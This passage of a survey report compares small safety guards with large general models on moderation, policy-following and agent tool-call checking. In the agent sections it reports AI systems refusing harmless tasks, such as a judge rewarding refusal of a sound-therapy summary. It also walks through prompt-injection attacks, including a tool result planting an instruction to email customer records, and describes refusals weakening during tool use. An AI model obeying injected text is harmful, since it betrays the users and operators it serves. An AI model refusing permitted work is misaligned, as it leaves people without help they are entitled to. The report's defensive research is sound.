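| Blend of three models | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | about 13% |

On this set, a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 77. The version trained on public data scored lower, though it distinguishes violations from other texts far better. Adding the generated data raised F1 by 23 points, but the model then flagged about half of the texts that broke only the neighbouring rule. Blending raised F1 by only four more points but removed most of those false alarms. On a set drawn from the public benchmark Aegis 2.0, the blend scored 88.0, close to the 88.5 of the version trained on public data alone.

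*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes an 8-billion-parameter guard that combines the two routes. The model learned the definitions of its 28 built-in harm categories in training, so the prompt gives only their names. An operator can also use the prompt to add a category, or to widen or narrow a built-in one. Yuvion's developers call the same model Yuvion-Guard-8B and say they produced it with their own training method, using data concentrated on guard tasks.

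To teach the model to follow changed rules, Alibaba had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write new rules for texts that were already labelled. Some rules reversed the original label, for example by banning the kind of content found in a harmless text. Others widened a category but still left the text outside it. Qwen3-32B then judged the text again, seeing only the text and the new rules, so that the label it had aimed for when writing the rules would not influence its judgement. A separate verifying model discarded cases where it disagreed with that judgement. Because the same text can violate one set of rules and be acceptable under another, the model being trained cannot rely on memorising which texts are harmful.

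The DynaGuard model covers rules that have little to do with harm. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and Capital One give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Standard harm categories don't cover refunds. The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000, including "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". They combined these into 40,000 policies and generated a conversation for each. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models are most reliable when they judge a single rule. DynaGuard's task is harder, because it must read the whole policy and decide whether the chatbot broke any part of it.

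DynaGuard's fine-tuning loss, −log p(label | rules, conversation), differs from Yuvion's mainly in the model's input. For a third of the examples, the model must also write its reasoning before the label. DynaGuard then uses GRPO with two safeguards that Yuvion's published formula does not include. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for diverging from a reference version.

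Training a model to follow arbitrary rules can make it worse at recognising ordinary harm, and vice versa. Hoover and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different data mixtures and tested it on WildGuard, a set of ordinary harms, and on DynaBench, their own set of conversations paired with policies. With only safety data, it scored 79.6 on WildGuard and 33.3 on DynaBench. With only policy data, it scored 68.0 and 75.4. An equal mixture with twice as many fine-tuning examples scored 74.5 and 71.8, a few points below the best result on each test. Mistral found a milder form of the same conflict and handled it by merging models that were already trained.

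### Tests with unfamiliar rules

A policy-adaptive model should be able to apply a rule that was not in its training data. This is hard to test because a rule with new wording can still cover a harm that was in the training data.

Mistral built its own adaptability test for Shieldstral. The test has 52 narrow categories under 26 broader and 12 very broad ones, and each of the 90 has one fixed question. For each category, a language model wrote one text that fits it and another that fits only a neighbouring category. Both texts are harmful and come with the same question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which had a policy prompt for each category and ran at high reasoning effort, scored an F1 of 94.1, against 91.3 for Shieldstral.

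The test categories differ from the training categories in name, scope and grouping. For instance, training had 15 narrow categories for hate and harassment, and the test has four. Mistral also used different language models and different starting texts for the test. It says that no narrow test category matches a training category one to one, but its own comparison lists a training counterpart for each of the test's 12 broad areas, with drug crimes falling under general criminal activity. The test therefore shows that Shieldstral can cope with new boundaries between familiar harms, but it provides little evidence about how the model would apply a less familiar rule, such as a gaming forum's ban on posts about cheating. Mistral also wrote the test texts using a method similar to the one behind the training data, which probably helps Shieldstral.

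The test is hard for guards with fixed categories because their judgements don't depend on the question. If half of the items fit the question, a guard that flags both texts in every pair has an F1 of 67. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores between 62.6 and 70.8 on the questions about physical harm, sexual abuse, hate and property crime, about what we would expect from a guard that detects harm but doesn't take the question into account. Shieldstral's lead of 20 or 30 points over such a guard shows that it uses the question, but doesn't show that it is better at detecting harm.

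Size does not explain the results among the models that read the policy. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety has 4 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning on this test. It beats Shieldstral on at least six of the twelve broad questions, and on physical harm it also beats gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, by 94.2 to 91.4. ShieldGemma, an older 9-billion-parameter guard that also accepts a policy, beats Shieldstral on at least five of the questions. Mistral's comparison includes no general models.

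Alibaba's tests of YuFeng-XGuard include general models, though none larger than 32 billion parameters. One test adds new rules for a shopping platform, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. YuFeng-XGuard has an F1 of 91 on this test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 77, mainly because it misses 36% of the violations. On the other test, which widens or narrows existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard leads by 75 to 67.

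The scores on that second test overstate how well the models perform. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flags 95% of the violations with a precision of only 52%, close to what a model would get by flagging everything in a set that is half violations. If the set has that mix, YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flags almost half of the permitted texts. A rule that permits something the model has learned to block seems much harder to apply than a new ban. Operators need such exceptions. A medical service, for example, has to allow explicit talk about anatomy.

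DynaBench comes closest to testing models on rules that are new in substance. Its 543 test conversations have policies with a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91, and no individual rule appears in both training and test. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard has an F1 of 73.1, compared with 60.7 for the Qwen3 model of the same size and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model from 2024. Llama Guard 3 scores 13.1, even though it accepts custom categories. Hoover and colleagues describe DynaGuard as competitive with frontier reasoning models, but a three-point lead over GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model in their main comparison, would not establish that.

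The labels seem fairly reliable, though the check on the test set was small. Several people reviewed 25 of its conversations and agreed with the label on 24. Overfitting is a bigger concern. *LPG* (2026), a paper on a rival guard that also reads policies, argues that DynaGuard has probably overfitted to how DynaBench words and orders its rules, and therefore also tests on a version with altered policies. Keeping the rules separate stops a model from memorising them, but not from getting used to one style of policy. An operator can easily check for this by rewording and reordering its own policy and seeing whether the verdicts change.

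### What reasoning adds

The table shows each model's F1 scores on DynaBench and the two Alibaba tests, both when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning first.

| Model | Test | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | New shopping rules | 49 | 92 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | New shopping rules | 81 | 95 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Widened or narrowed rules | 7 | 71 |
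| Qwen3, 32 billion | Widened or narrowed rules | 66 | 77 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | DynaBench | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | DynaBench | 51.1 | 22.0 |

Reasoning helps an 8-billion-parameter model without policy training a great deal, but it makes almost no difference to DynaGuard. Similarly, YuFeng-XGuard scores 91 on the shopping rules with a direct answer, while its base model needs reasoning to reach 92. Training on policies seems to let a small model apply them faster, with about the accuracy it could already reach by reasoning. The speed is useful to an operator that has to check every message, but the trained model is no more accurate than a well-prompted general model of the same size. The widened and narrowed rules are an exception, as YuFeng-XGuard scores 75 on them and its base model with reasoning scores 71.

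Size also matters less once a model reasons. Increasing a model from 8 to 32 billion parameters raises the shopping score by 32 points when it answers directly, but by three points when it reasons first. A comparison between a small specialised model and a large general one can therefore depend heavily on whether the testers let the general model reason.

GuardReasoner shows that the kind of reasoning matters too. It was trained to reason about fixed harm categories, and its score on DynaBench falls by more than half when it reasons. Perhaps the reasoning makes it apply those categories instead of the policy it is given.

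An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 points to a similar limit. Hoover and colleagues trained one version only to give labels and another with written reasoning and GRPO. On DynaBench, the label-only version scored 75.9 and the reasoning version 75.4. On WildGuard, which tests ordinary harms that were not in either version's training data, the label-only version scored 53.2 and the reasoning version 68.0. Reasoning may help most where a model has to go beyond its training data, but the experiment added reasoning and GRPO together, so it cannot separate their effects.

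Written reasons have uses besides improving accuracy, but it matters whether the model writes them before or after the label. YuFeng-XGuard outputs the label as its first token and the explanation afterwards, so an operator can save time by stopping after the label, but the explanation cannot have influenced it. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons first, so its reasoning can affect the label. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the observed safety challenges, so a moderator who relies on the stated reason should still check it against the policy.

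Explanations can also help another model correct itself. Hoover and colleagues had Ministral-8B answer prompts with strict formatting instructions, and sent it DynaGuard's explanations whenever it broke one. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guards, GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard, left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

### What a rule change costs

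When a policy is trained into a model's weights, changing a rule requires more training. To update Yuvion, experts look for gaps in its knowledge, collect texts about the new rules and continue pretraining the model on them. They then check that it has learned the new material without losing old abilities. The developers do not report how long an update takes or what it costs. Yuvion also takes an instruction with each item, so an operator could add an urgent rule there before the model is retrained, but the published tests do not show how well it would follow a rule that conflicts with its training.

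To change the rules that a policy-adaptive model applies, an operator only has to edit the policy text. Somebody who knows the rules but cannot train a model could do this, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists programme managers as well as engineers among the intended users. The drawback is that the model has to process the policy with every post it checks. If the policy runs to 1,000 tokens and a post to 50, that is 21 times as much text as the post alone, although software can store and reuse some of the work on the policy. gpt-oss-safeguard also needs time to reason about each post.

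Each Shieldstral check is fast but answers only one question, so a platform with 20 separate rules needs up to 20 checks per post. The operator could first ask a broad question about harm and ask the specific ones only if the answer is yes, but that would miss posts that break a house rule without being harmful in general. DynaGuard processes all the rules together and returns one verdict. The guard described in *AdaGuard* lists every rule that an agent broke. Its training changes either a rule or an action while keeping the other fixed, so that the model learns how each change affects the list of broken rules.

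Neither route removes the need for labelled examples. An operator that edits a policy still has to check whether the model applies the new version correctly, and Alibaba's test with narrowed rules suggests that it often may not. Where a platform already has many labelled examples and stable rules, training a classifier can give better results. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges this for some complex risks. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard mainly where examples are scarce, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

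## Reinforcement learning for safety work that uses tools

An AI agent can delete a file or send a payment, so a wrong decision may be impossible to undo. Developers use reinforcement learning to train moderators to look things up before ruling on a post, agents to refuse harmful tasks, and separate guards to check an agent's tool calls before they run. These projects all use GRPO, so they differ mainly in what they reward. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others, since a model that is good at calling tools may also call them for malicious users.

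### Teaching a moderator to use tools

*Yuvion LLM* describes a trademark complaint against a product listing. Under the platform's rules, the reviewer must look for the trademark in the product's text and, if it isn't there, in the pictures. A text model needs an image-checking tool for the second step. Before its tool training, Yuvion skipped that tool and called the one that submits a verdict. After the training, it checked the main and detail images first.

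The training rewards each output as follows:

reward = format (0 or 1) + correctness (−3 to 3)

The format part of the reward is 1 if the output has the required structure. The correctness part compares the tool name, parameter names and parameter values in the model's tool call with those in a reference call. Alibaba took this reward from ToolRL, an earlier method for training tool use.

In the trademark case, suppose each of the three comparisons contributes a score from −1 to 1, and the reference call has two parameters, the trademark and the types of image to check.

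| The model's call | Format | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image checker, right trademark, main and detail images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Image checker, right trademark, main images only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Straight to a verdict | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If GRPO samples the first call once, the second twice and the third once, their advantages are +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. The model therefore becomes more likely to make the nearly right call and much less likely to skip the check. With an all-or-nothing reward, the advantages would be +1.73 for the perfect call and −0.58 for each of the others, so training would discourage the nearly right call as strongly as skipping the check.

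The reward does not account for the harm a wrong decision would cause. A model that skips the check gets −2 whether it then lets a counterfeit through or blocks an honest seller. A model could also lose points for using a method that works as well as the reference, such as checking the two types of image in separate calls.

Yuvion has a second reward for searching, which it may need when a ruling depends on the latest regulation or on whether a claim is true:

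reward = result + β × execution

For the result part, another language model compares Yuvion's final answer with a reference answer. The execution part penalises malformed calls, dead links and searches that return nothing, and β sets its weight. The penalty for empty searches might be a problem in moderation, where finding no source for a rumour can be useful evidence.

The developers tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage of this training. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on three benchmarks. API-Bank tests choosing and running tools during a conversation, BFCL tests function calling, and Seal-0 has questions that take several searches to answer.

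| Version | API-Bank | BFCL | Seal-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 87.60 | 64.69 | 30.63 |
| After safety fine-tuning | 83.75 | 45.07 | 19.82 |
| After reinforcement learning on tool calls | 88.78 | 54.64 | 31.53 |
| After further reinforcement learning on search | 90.45 | 66.16 | 40.54 |

The BFCL column shows the loss of function-calling skill described earlier, and safety fine-tuning also lowered the model's Seal-0 score by about a third. Training on search restored slightly more of the BFCL score than training on tool calls did, although BFCL mainly tests function calling. The penalty for malformed calls may have helped, or the model may have needed more training of any kind. The ablation can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a model given the same amount of extra training on tool calls alone.

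The finished Yuvion model averages 65.7 over the three tests, close to the 66.1 of Qwen3-Max, a much larger general model. Two other models in the comparison average 68.5 and 70.6. Yuvion leads only on API-Bank, and on Seal-0 it scores 40.5 against a best of 54.1.

The three tests measure how well a model uses tools, not whether it is safe. A model could do well on them while carrying out any harmful request it received. Alibaba's in-house tests are closer to a moderator's work, and the agent training made little difference on them. It raised the average on five business tests from 86.3 to 87.3, but the whole gain came from one test, extracting names from documents that contain sensitive data. On the other four, which cover moderation and risk detection, the average fell slightly.

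Alibaba reports an agent version only for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show whether the 8-billion version, the subject of the company's best-known claim about small models, could learn this work.

### Refusal weakens once a model has tools

Many models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in ordinary chat, and several findings suggest that they refuse less reliably when they act as agents.

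*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether 11 models that can process images refuse harmful requests. The requests came from three public test sets and included pictures, such as a photo of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with optional tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text in the image or running code. GPT-5.2 judged whether the model had refused, and agreed with human judges 97% of the time in a check.

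All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse requests when they had tools, on all three test sets. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest, from 38.7% to 51.3%. AdaReasoner, the smallest model in the study, has 7 billion parameters and was specially trained to use tools. Its failure rate rose by 4.9 points, slightly less than the average, but it already failed on 66% of the requests without tools. The study included only one small model, so we can't tell how much of that high failure rate is due to size.

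The researchers think that tool results obscure the harmful request as they accumulate after it. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it called no tools and became more common with each additional call. This isn't conclusive, because a model may call more tools on requests that are harder to judge. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer made all the models refuse more often, which fits the explanation. This step is also easy for an operator to add.

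The tools' output seems to matter less. Failures were almost exactly as common with a fake zoom tool that always returned the original picture (34.2%) as with a real one (34.0%). The wording of the prompts also had little effect.

This study counted harmful answers, but harmful actions are the bigger worry with agents. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, cite earlier work in which models that refuse a harmful request in chat often comply when the same task arrives as a series of tool calls. Each step can look harmless by itself, so no single message resembles the requests the model learned to refuse.

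### Teaching an agent when to act and when to refuse

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, published a training method for this problem in March 2026. They call it MOSAIC. It changes the agent itself, which goes through three steps on each turn:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. If it sees a need, it writes a safety check, which considers possible harm, actions that can't be undone, changes to permissions and suspicious tool results.
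3. It calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a special refusal tool that ends the run and records the reason.

Training can reward refusal directly because refusing is one of the agent's actions. The agent also learns when to write a safety check, so it does not have to write one before every routine step.

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 harmless and harmful agent tasks. The agent attempts each task four times, and a language model compares the trajectories (the full records of the runs) in pairs. A trajectory gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie.

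If a tool result contains a planted instruction to email customer records to an outsider, one run might ignore it, a second might open the records and then stop, a third might write the email but not send it, and a fourth might send it. Pairwise comparison would score these runs 3, 2, 1 and 0. A judge that rated each run separately as acceptable or unacceptable might give the middle two the same mark, so the agent would not learn that stopping earlier is better.

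The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns:

reward = pairwise score + format − max(0, (tokens − 400) ÷ 400)

An agent loses one point for a turn of 800 tokens, the same as for losing a comparison with another run. An agent that writes too much can therefore gain as much reward by writing less as by being safer than one of the other runs.

The judge could also teach the agent to be overcautious by rewarding refusals of harmless tasks. In one published example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The trajectory in which the agent refuses scores 2 out of 3, while two in which it answers score 1 and 0.5. In those two, the agent answered from memory without using the tools, which is a reason to mark them down. But under the judge's instructions, an agent should not refuse a harmless task.

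Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same three steps and refusal tool, without training them. The table gives percentages, except for the harm score, which is an average out of 100. Harm scores and refusals of harmless tasks come from AgentHarm, which pairs openly malicious tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty. The other columns come from Agent Security Bench, where a malicious instruction appears either in the user's prompt (direct injection) or in a tool's output (indirect injection).

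| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Direct injections that succeed | Indirect injections that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 9 | 13 | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after | 8 | 23 | 29 | 43 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 18 | 13 | 55 | 40 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 9 | 15 | 42 | 33 | 84 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion), before | 6 | 43 | 19 | 28 | 78 |
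| Phi-4, after | 9 | 19 | 28 | 39 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 31 | 0 | 76 | 67 | 89 |
| GPT-4o with the three steps | 7 | 19 | 21 | 27 | 93 |
| GPT-5, plain | 11 | 0 | 42 | 3 | 98 |
| GPT-5 with the three steps | 6 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 99 |

The trained models outperform plain GPT-4o on agent safety, but the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that they also outperform plain GPT-5. All three narrowly beat GPT-5 on the harm score, and two narrowly beat it on direct injection. On indirect injection, GPT-5 is far ahead, with 3% of attacks succeeding compared with 33% to 43% for the small models. Indirect injection is arguably more important for an operator, since the attacker only needs to plant text where the agent will read it.

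The comparison with plain GPT-4o also gives the small models an advantage, because GPT-4o has not been a leading model for a long time and anyone who uses it could add the three steps. With those steps, GPT-4o resists all three kinds of misuse better than any of the trained small models, and it completes more harmless tasks.

The training helped each small model in a different way. Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer, refusing 87% of harmful tasks after training with the full method, up from 74% before. Training it to reason without a separate, explicit safety check lowered refusals to 59%. Replacing the pairwise comparisons with separate marks for each run reduced refusals to 79% and let 51% of direct injections through, compared with 42% under the full method.

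The 4-billion-parameter model hardly became safer on malicious tasks or indirect injection, though it resisted direct injection better. Its main improvement was finishing almost twice as many harmless tasks, because it stopped repeating its reasoning. Its turns on harmless AgentHarm tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262. The model wrote a safety check, the method's central step, on only 0.1% of its AgentHarm turns, so the length penalty probably explains more of its improvement than the checks do.

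Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut that rate by more than half but made the model worse on every safety measure in the table.

The training carried over to a different kind of risk. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether an agent reveals private information while using tools, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 32% of runs before training and 26% after. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but the model became less helpful.

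### Checking each call before it runs

An operator that rents its model from another company cannot retrain the agent, but a separate guard model can check each proposed tool call and intervene before it runs. Most guard models were trained on chat messages, though, and a tool call can be dangerous without containing any harmful language. For example, a request to transfer money looks the same whether the account number came from the user or from an attacker's web page.

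In January 2026, Mou, Xue and colleagues presented TS-Guard, a guard for agents' tool calls, and TS-Bench, a test set, in *ToolSafe*. They recorded agents working on existing benchmarks and labelled each proposed call as safe, controversial or unsafe. The danger can come from a harmful request, an injected instruction, a harmful tool, or risky arguments passed to an ordinary tool.

TS-Guard is based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, and writes a short analysis. It then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and how safe the call is. Its reward depends on all three answers:

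reward = 1 − (number of wrong answers ÷ 3)

Rewarding all three answers gave better results than rewarding the safety rating alone, and reduced false alarms. However, a guard can then receive two thirds of the reward while getting the safety rating wrong.

The table shows F1 scores on the three parts of TS-Bench, counting controversial calls as unsafe.

| Model | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo |
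|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard (7 billion) | 90.2 | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it is based on | 80.2 | 63.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 86.4 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 86.3 | 13.6 | 3.2 |

The two chat guards do well on AgentHarm, where the user's request is openly malicious, and very poorly on the other two parts, where many of the attacks come from injected text. Qwen3Guard finds fewer than 2% of the unsafe calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which ordinary office-style tasks contain planted instructions. GPT-4o catches every unsafe call from AgentDojo, but its published scores imply that it also flags about 62% of the safe ones, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. GPT-4o seems to treat any call as suspect once an injected instruction appears anywhere in the record.

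TS-Guard's biggest lead is on Agent Security Bench, which also supplied more than two thirds of its training data. The benchmark's training and test examples come from different fields of work but use the same style of attack. AgentDojo is a fairer test because TS-Guard was not trained on it.

GPT-4o was also a weak comparison by 2026. When a different group later tested TS-Guard on the AgentDojo part, it had an F1 of 83.5, below GPT-5.4 (90.3) and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (91.3). TS-Guard therefore beat GPT-4o at this task, but not these newer large general models.

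### Telling the agent what is wrong

When a guard finds an unsafe call, Mou and colleagues' TS-Flow sends the guard's analysis back to the agent, which can then try a safer step. Stopping the agent is the simplest response, but it also ends the user's legitimate task, and an attacker can exploit this by planting instructions that trigger the guard.

Both approaches were tried with TS-Guard. The table gives the share of injected attacks that succeeded and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent, GPT-4o, completed.

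| Arrangement | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Direct injection: attacks | Direct injection: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2 | 26.9 | 82.3 | 12.5 |
| Stop the agent | 1.0 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Send feedback | 1.2 | 42.8 | 6.8 | 18.9 |

Giving the agent feedback blocks nearly as many attacks as stopping it, and lets it complete far more of its work. It even completes more than it did without a guard, because successful attacks also divert it from the user's task.

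The paper's summary reports that TS-Flow reduces harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raises the completion of harmless tasks by about 10% under prompt injection. The first figure understates the relative reduction. Across two agents and three sets of injection attacks, the average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 5%, which is a drop of 65 percentage points but a relative reduction of over 90%. The second figure is harder to derive from the same six comparisons, in which completion rose by just under 7 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 16 points.

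With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, 7% of the attacks in one set succeeded when the guard's feedback included its full analysis, compared with 26% when it included only the safety rating. A guard that returns only a verdict would therefore be much less useful here, even if its verdicts were equally accurate. Mou and colleagues note that the agent sometimes fails to use the feedback because the agent and the guard were trained separately.

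### Balancing missed attacks against false alarms

Guards for agents tend to make far more errors of one kind, either missing unsafe actions or flagging safe ones. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several guards and found that TS-Guard correctly classified 94% of safe actions but only 75% of unsafe ones. AgentDoG, another specialised guard, correctly classified 99% of unsafe actions but only 27% of safe ones. Their own guard, StepGuard, which appeared in August 2026, has 4 billion parameters and uses two methods to avoid this imbalance.

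A program called StepGen generates training data for the guard. It plans an agent's run, specifying which step is the first unsafe one, and simulates the run. It then writes two safe continuations from the point just before that step, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. All three versions begin the same way, so the guard can only tell them apart by what the agent does next. StepGen also writes a harmless run with the same tools, to stop the guard from learning that certain tools are always dangerous. Adding such runs raised F1 on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench from 69.2 to 75.2.

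The second method is a change to GRPO. The guard gets half a point for the right verdict and another half for naming the right type of risk, but only if the verdict was right. Unlike TS-Guard, it earns nothing for a good explanation of a wrong verdict. The training procedure then compares the guard's accuracy on safe and unsafe actions, and multiplies the advantages for whichever group is doing worse:

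weight = 1 + λ × (gap in accuracy)

After supervised fine-tuning, StepGuard correctly classified 69.3% of safe actions and 91.1% of unsafe ones, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. With λ set to 2, safe actions would get a weight of about 1.44 and unsafe ones a weight of 1. The weights change with the gap, which keeps the guard from overcorrecting. Ordinary GRPO left a gap of 13 points, while GRPO with these changing weights reduced it to 8. Fixed weights narrowed the gap by the same amount but lowered accuracy on unsafe actions to 77.5%, compared with 86.4% for the changing weights.

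The next table compares StepGuard with larger models. The first two columns cover the parts of TS-Bench based on AgentDojo and AgentHarm, where the guard judges one proposed tool call. The last column averages three tests in which the guard judges a completed run. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Model | Calls, AgentDojo | Calls, AgentHarm | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (4 billion) | 95.7 / 93.0 | 73.8 / 75.2 | 83.0 / 83.3 |
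| Qwen3-4B, its base model | 86.6 / 72.6 | 72.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 94.6 / 91.3 | 71.3 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 82.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9 / 90.3 | 68.8 / 76.4 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 73.0 / 26.1 | 82.2 / 82.3 | 46.5 / 15.7 |

StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, roughly equals GPT-5.4 here, which is better evidence for small models than TS-Guard's win over GPT-4o. On the AgentDojo calls, StepGuard leads in both accuracy and F1. On the AgentHarm calls, it has higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 but lower F1. Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, beats both models on the AgentHarm calls, presumably because the danger is already visible in the user's request.

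The tie on completed runs depends largely on one of the three tests, ATBench, where StepGuard scores 71.2% and GPT-5.4 scores 65.9%. GPT-5.4 leads by two to three points on the other two. StepGuard's training resembled ATBench because StepGen follows that test in choosing its tools and types of risk. GPT-5.4 also wrote the responses used to fine-tune StepGuard, so the small model could learn from the large one's reasoning, and building it still required access to a large model.

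The researchers tested whether StepGuard could recognise unfamiliar risks. They used only supervised fine-tuning to train a version on two sources of risk, harmful user instructions and indirect prompt injection. It was right 74.9% of the time on six other sources, compared with 49.6% for the base model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. The test examples also came from ATBench, so their format was already familiar from training.

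Zheng and colleagues also tested whether an agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, remains useful with the guard switched on, which high scores on recorded calls don't guarantee. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of the same kind, StepGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77%, to about 5%, while the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The balanced training helped here too, raising the completion rate by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 points on AgentDyn compared with ordinary GRPO, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points.

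AgentHarm was much harder, because its harmless tasks closely resemble its malicious ones. StepGuard lowered the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. The other guards had a similar trade-off. An operator such as a security company, whose users often have legitimate reasons for requests that sound dangerous, could lose about a quarter of the harmless tasks its agent would otherwise complete.

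## Small against large on content moderation test sets

Most direct comparisons between small and large safety models come from content moderation. The simplest tests use a fixed set of posts that people have already labelled, and nobody rewrites the posts to get past the model being tested.

### Yuvion on eight public sets

*Yuvion LLM* compares Alibaba's two models with general models on eight public test sets. Every model received the text with a short description of the possible labels and had to answer in a fixed format. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

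| Test set | Yuvion-8B | Qwen3-8B, its base | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Max | Yuvion-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseHarm (harmful Chinese content) | 96.8 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 87.9 | 97.9 |
| COLD (offensive Chinese) | 69.6 | 61.2 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 76.5 | 79.3 | 72.9 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| HateXplain (English hate speech) | 58.5 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| ToxiGen (implied toxicity) | 83.3 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
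| Jigsaw (toxic English comments) | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| CivilComments (comments in a more natural mix) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 81.6 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Average | 73.3 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 78.2 |

Yuvion-8B and GPT-5.4 are roughly level on these eight sets. Yuvion averages about one point more than GPT-5.4 and slightly less than Qwen3-Max. It beats GPT-5.4 on four sets and loses on the other four, and its lead depends on which sets go into the average. GPT-5.4 is ahead by 70.4 to 69.9 if only ChineseHarm is left out, and by 72.0 to 71.8 if only ToxiGen is. There is a good case for leaving out SafetyBench, since answering multiple-choice questions is not moderation, and that widens Yuvion's lead to 72.1 against 69.8.

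Yuvion's base model, Qwen3-8B, had no special safety training and is only 2.3 points behind GPT-5.4. On ChineseHarm it beats GPT-5.4 by 5.5 points, so nearly half of Yuvion's lead there comes from Qwen3. Yuvion's training improved four of the eight scores by 6 to 10 points and slightly lowered the other four. Among the Qwen3 models without this training, the 32-billion-parameter version averages 69.1, slightly less than the 8-billion one, so larger size did not help. Since a general model with 8 billion parameters can nearly match GPT-5.4 on these sets, a specialised one that does so is weak evidence that specialised training helps.

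The evidence for the 32-billion-parameter model is stronger. It beats GPT-5.4 on six sets and its base model on all eight, and its average is still clearly ahead when ChineseHarm is excluded (75.4 against 70.4). Safety training raised its average by 9.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the smaller model.

The general models might also have done better with different prompts. The developers say that several of them over-moderated. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, scores 34.5 on ToxiGen. A model that gave every item in an evenly split set the same label would score 33.3, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably using the wrong threshold for toxicity, which a better prompt might have fixed. The developers also don't report how much reasoning GPT-5.4 was allowed to do, although reasoning made a great difference to Qwen3-8B in Alibaba's tests of YuFeng-XGuard.

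### Guard tests and win rates

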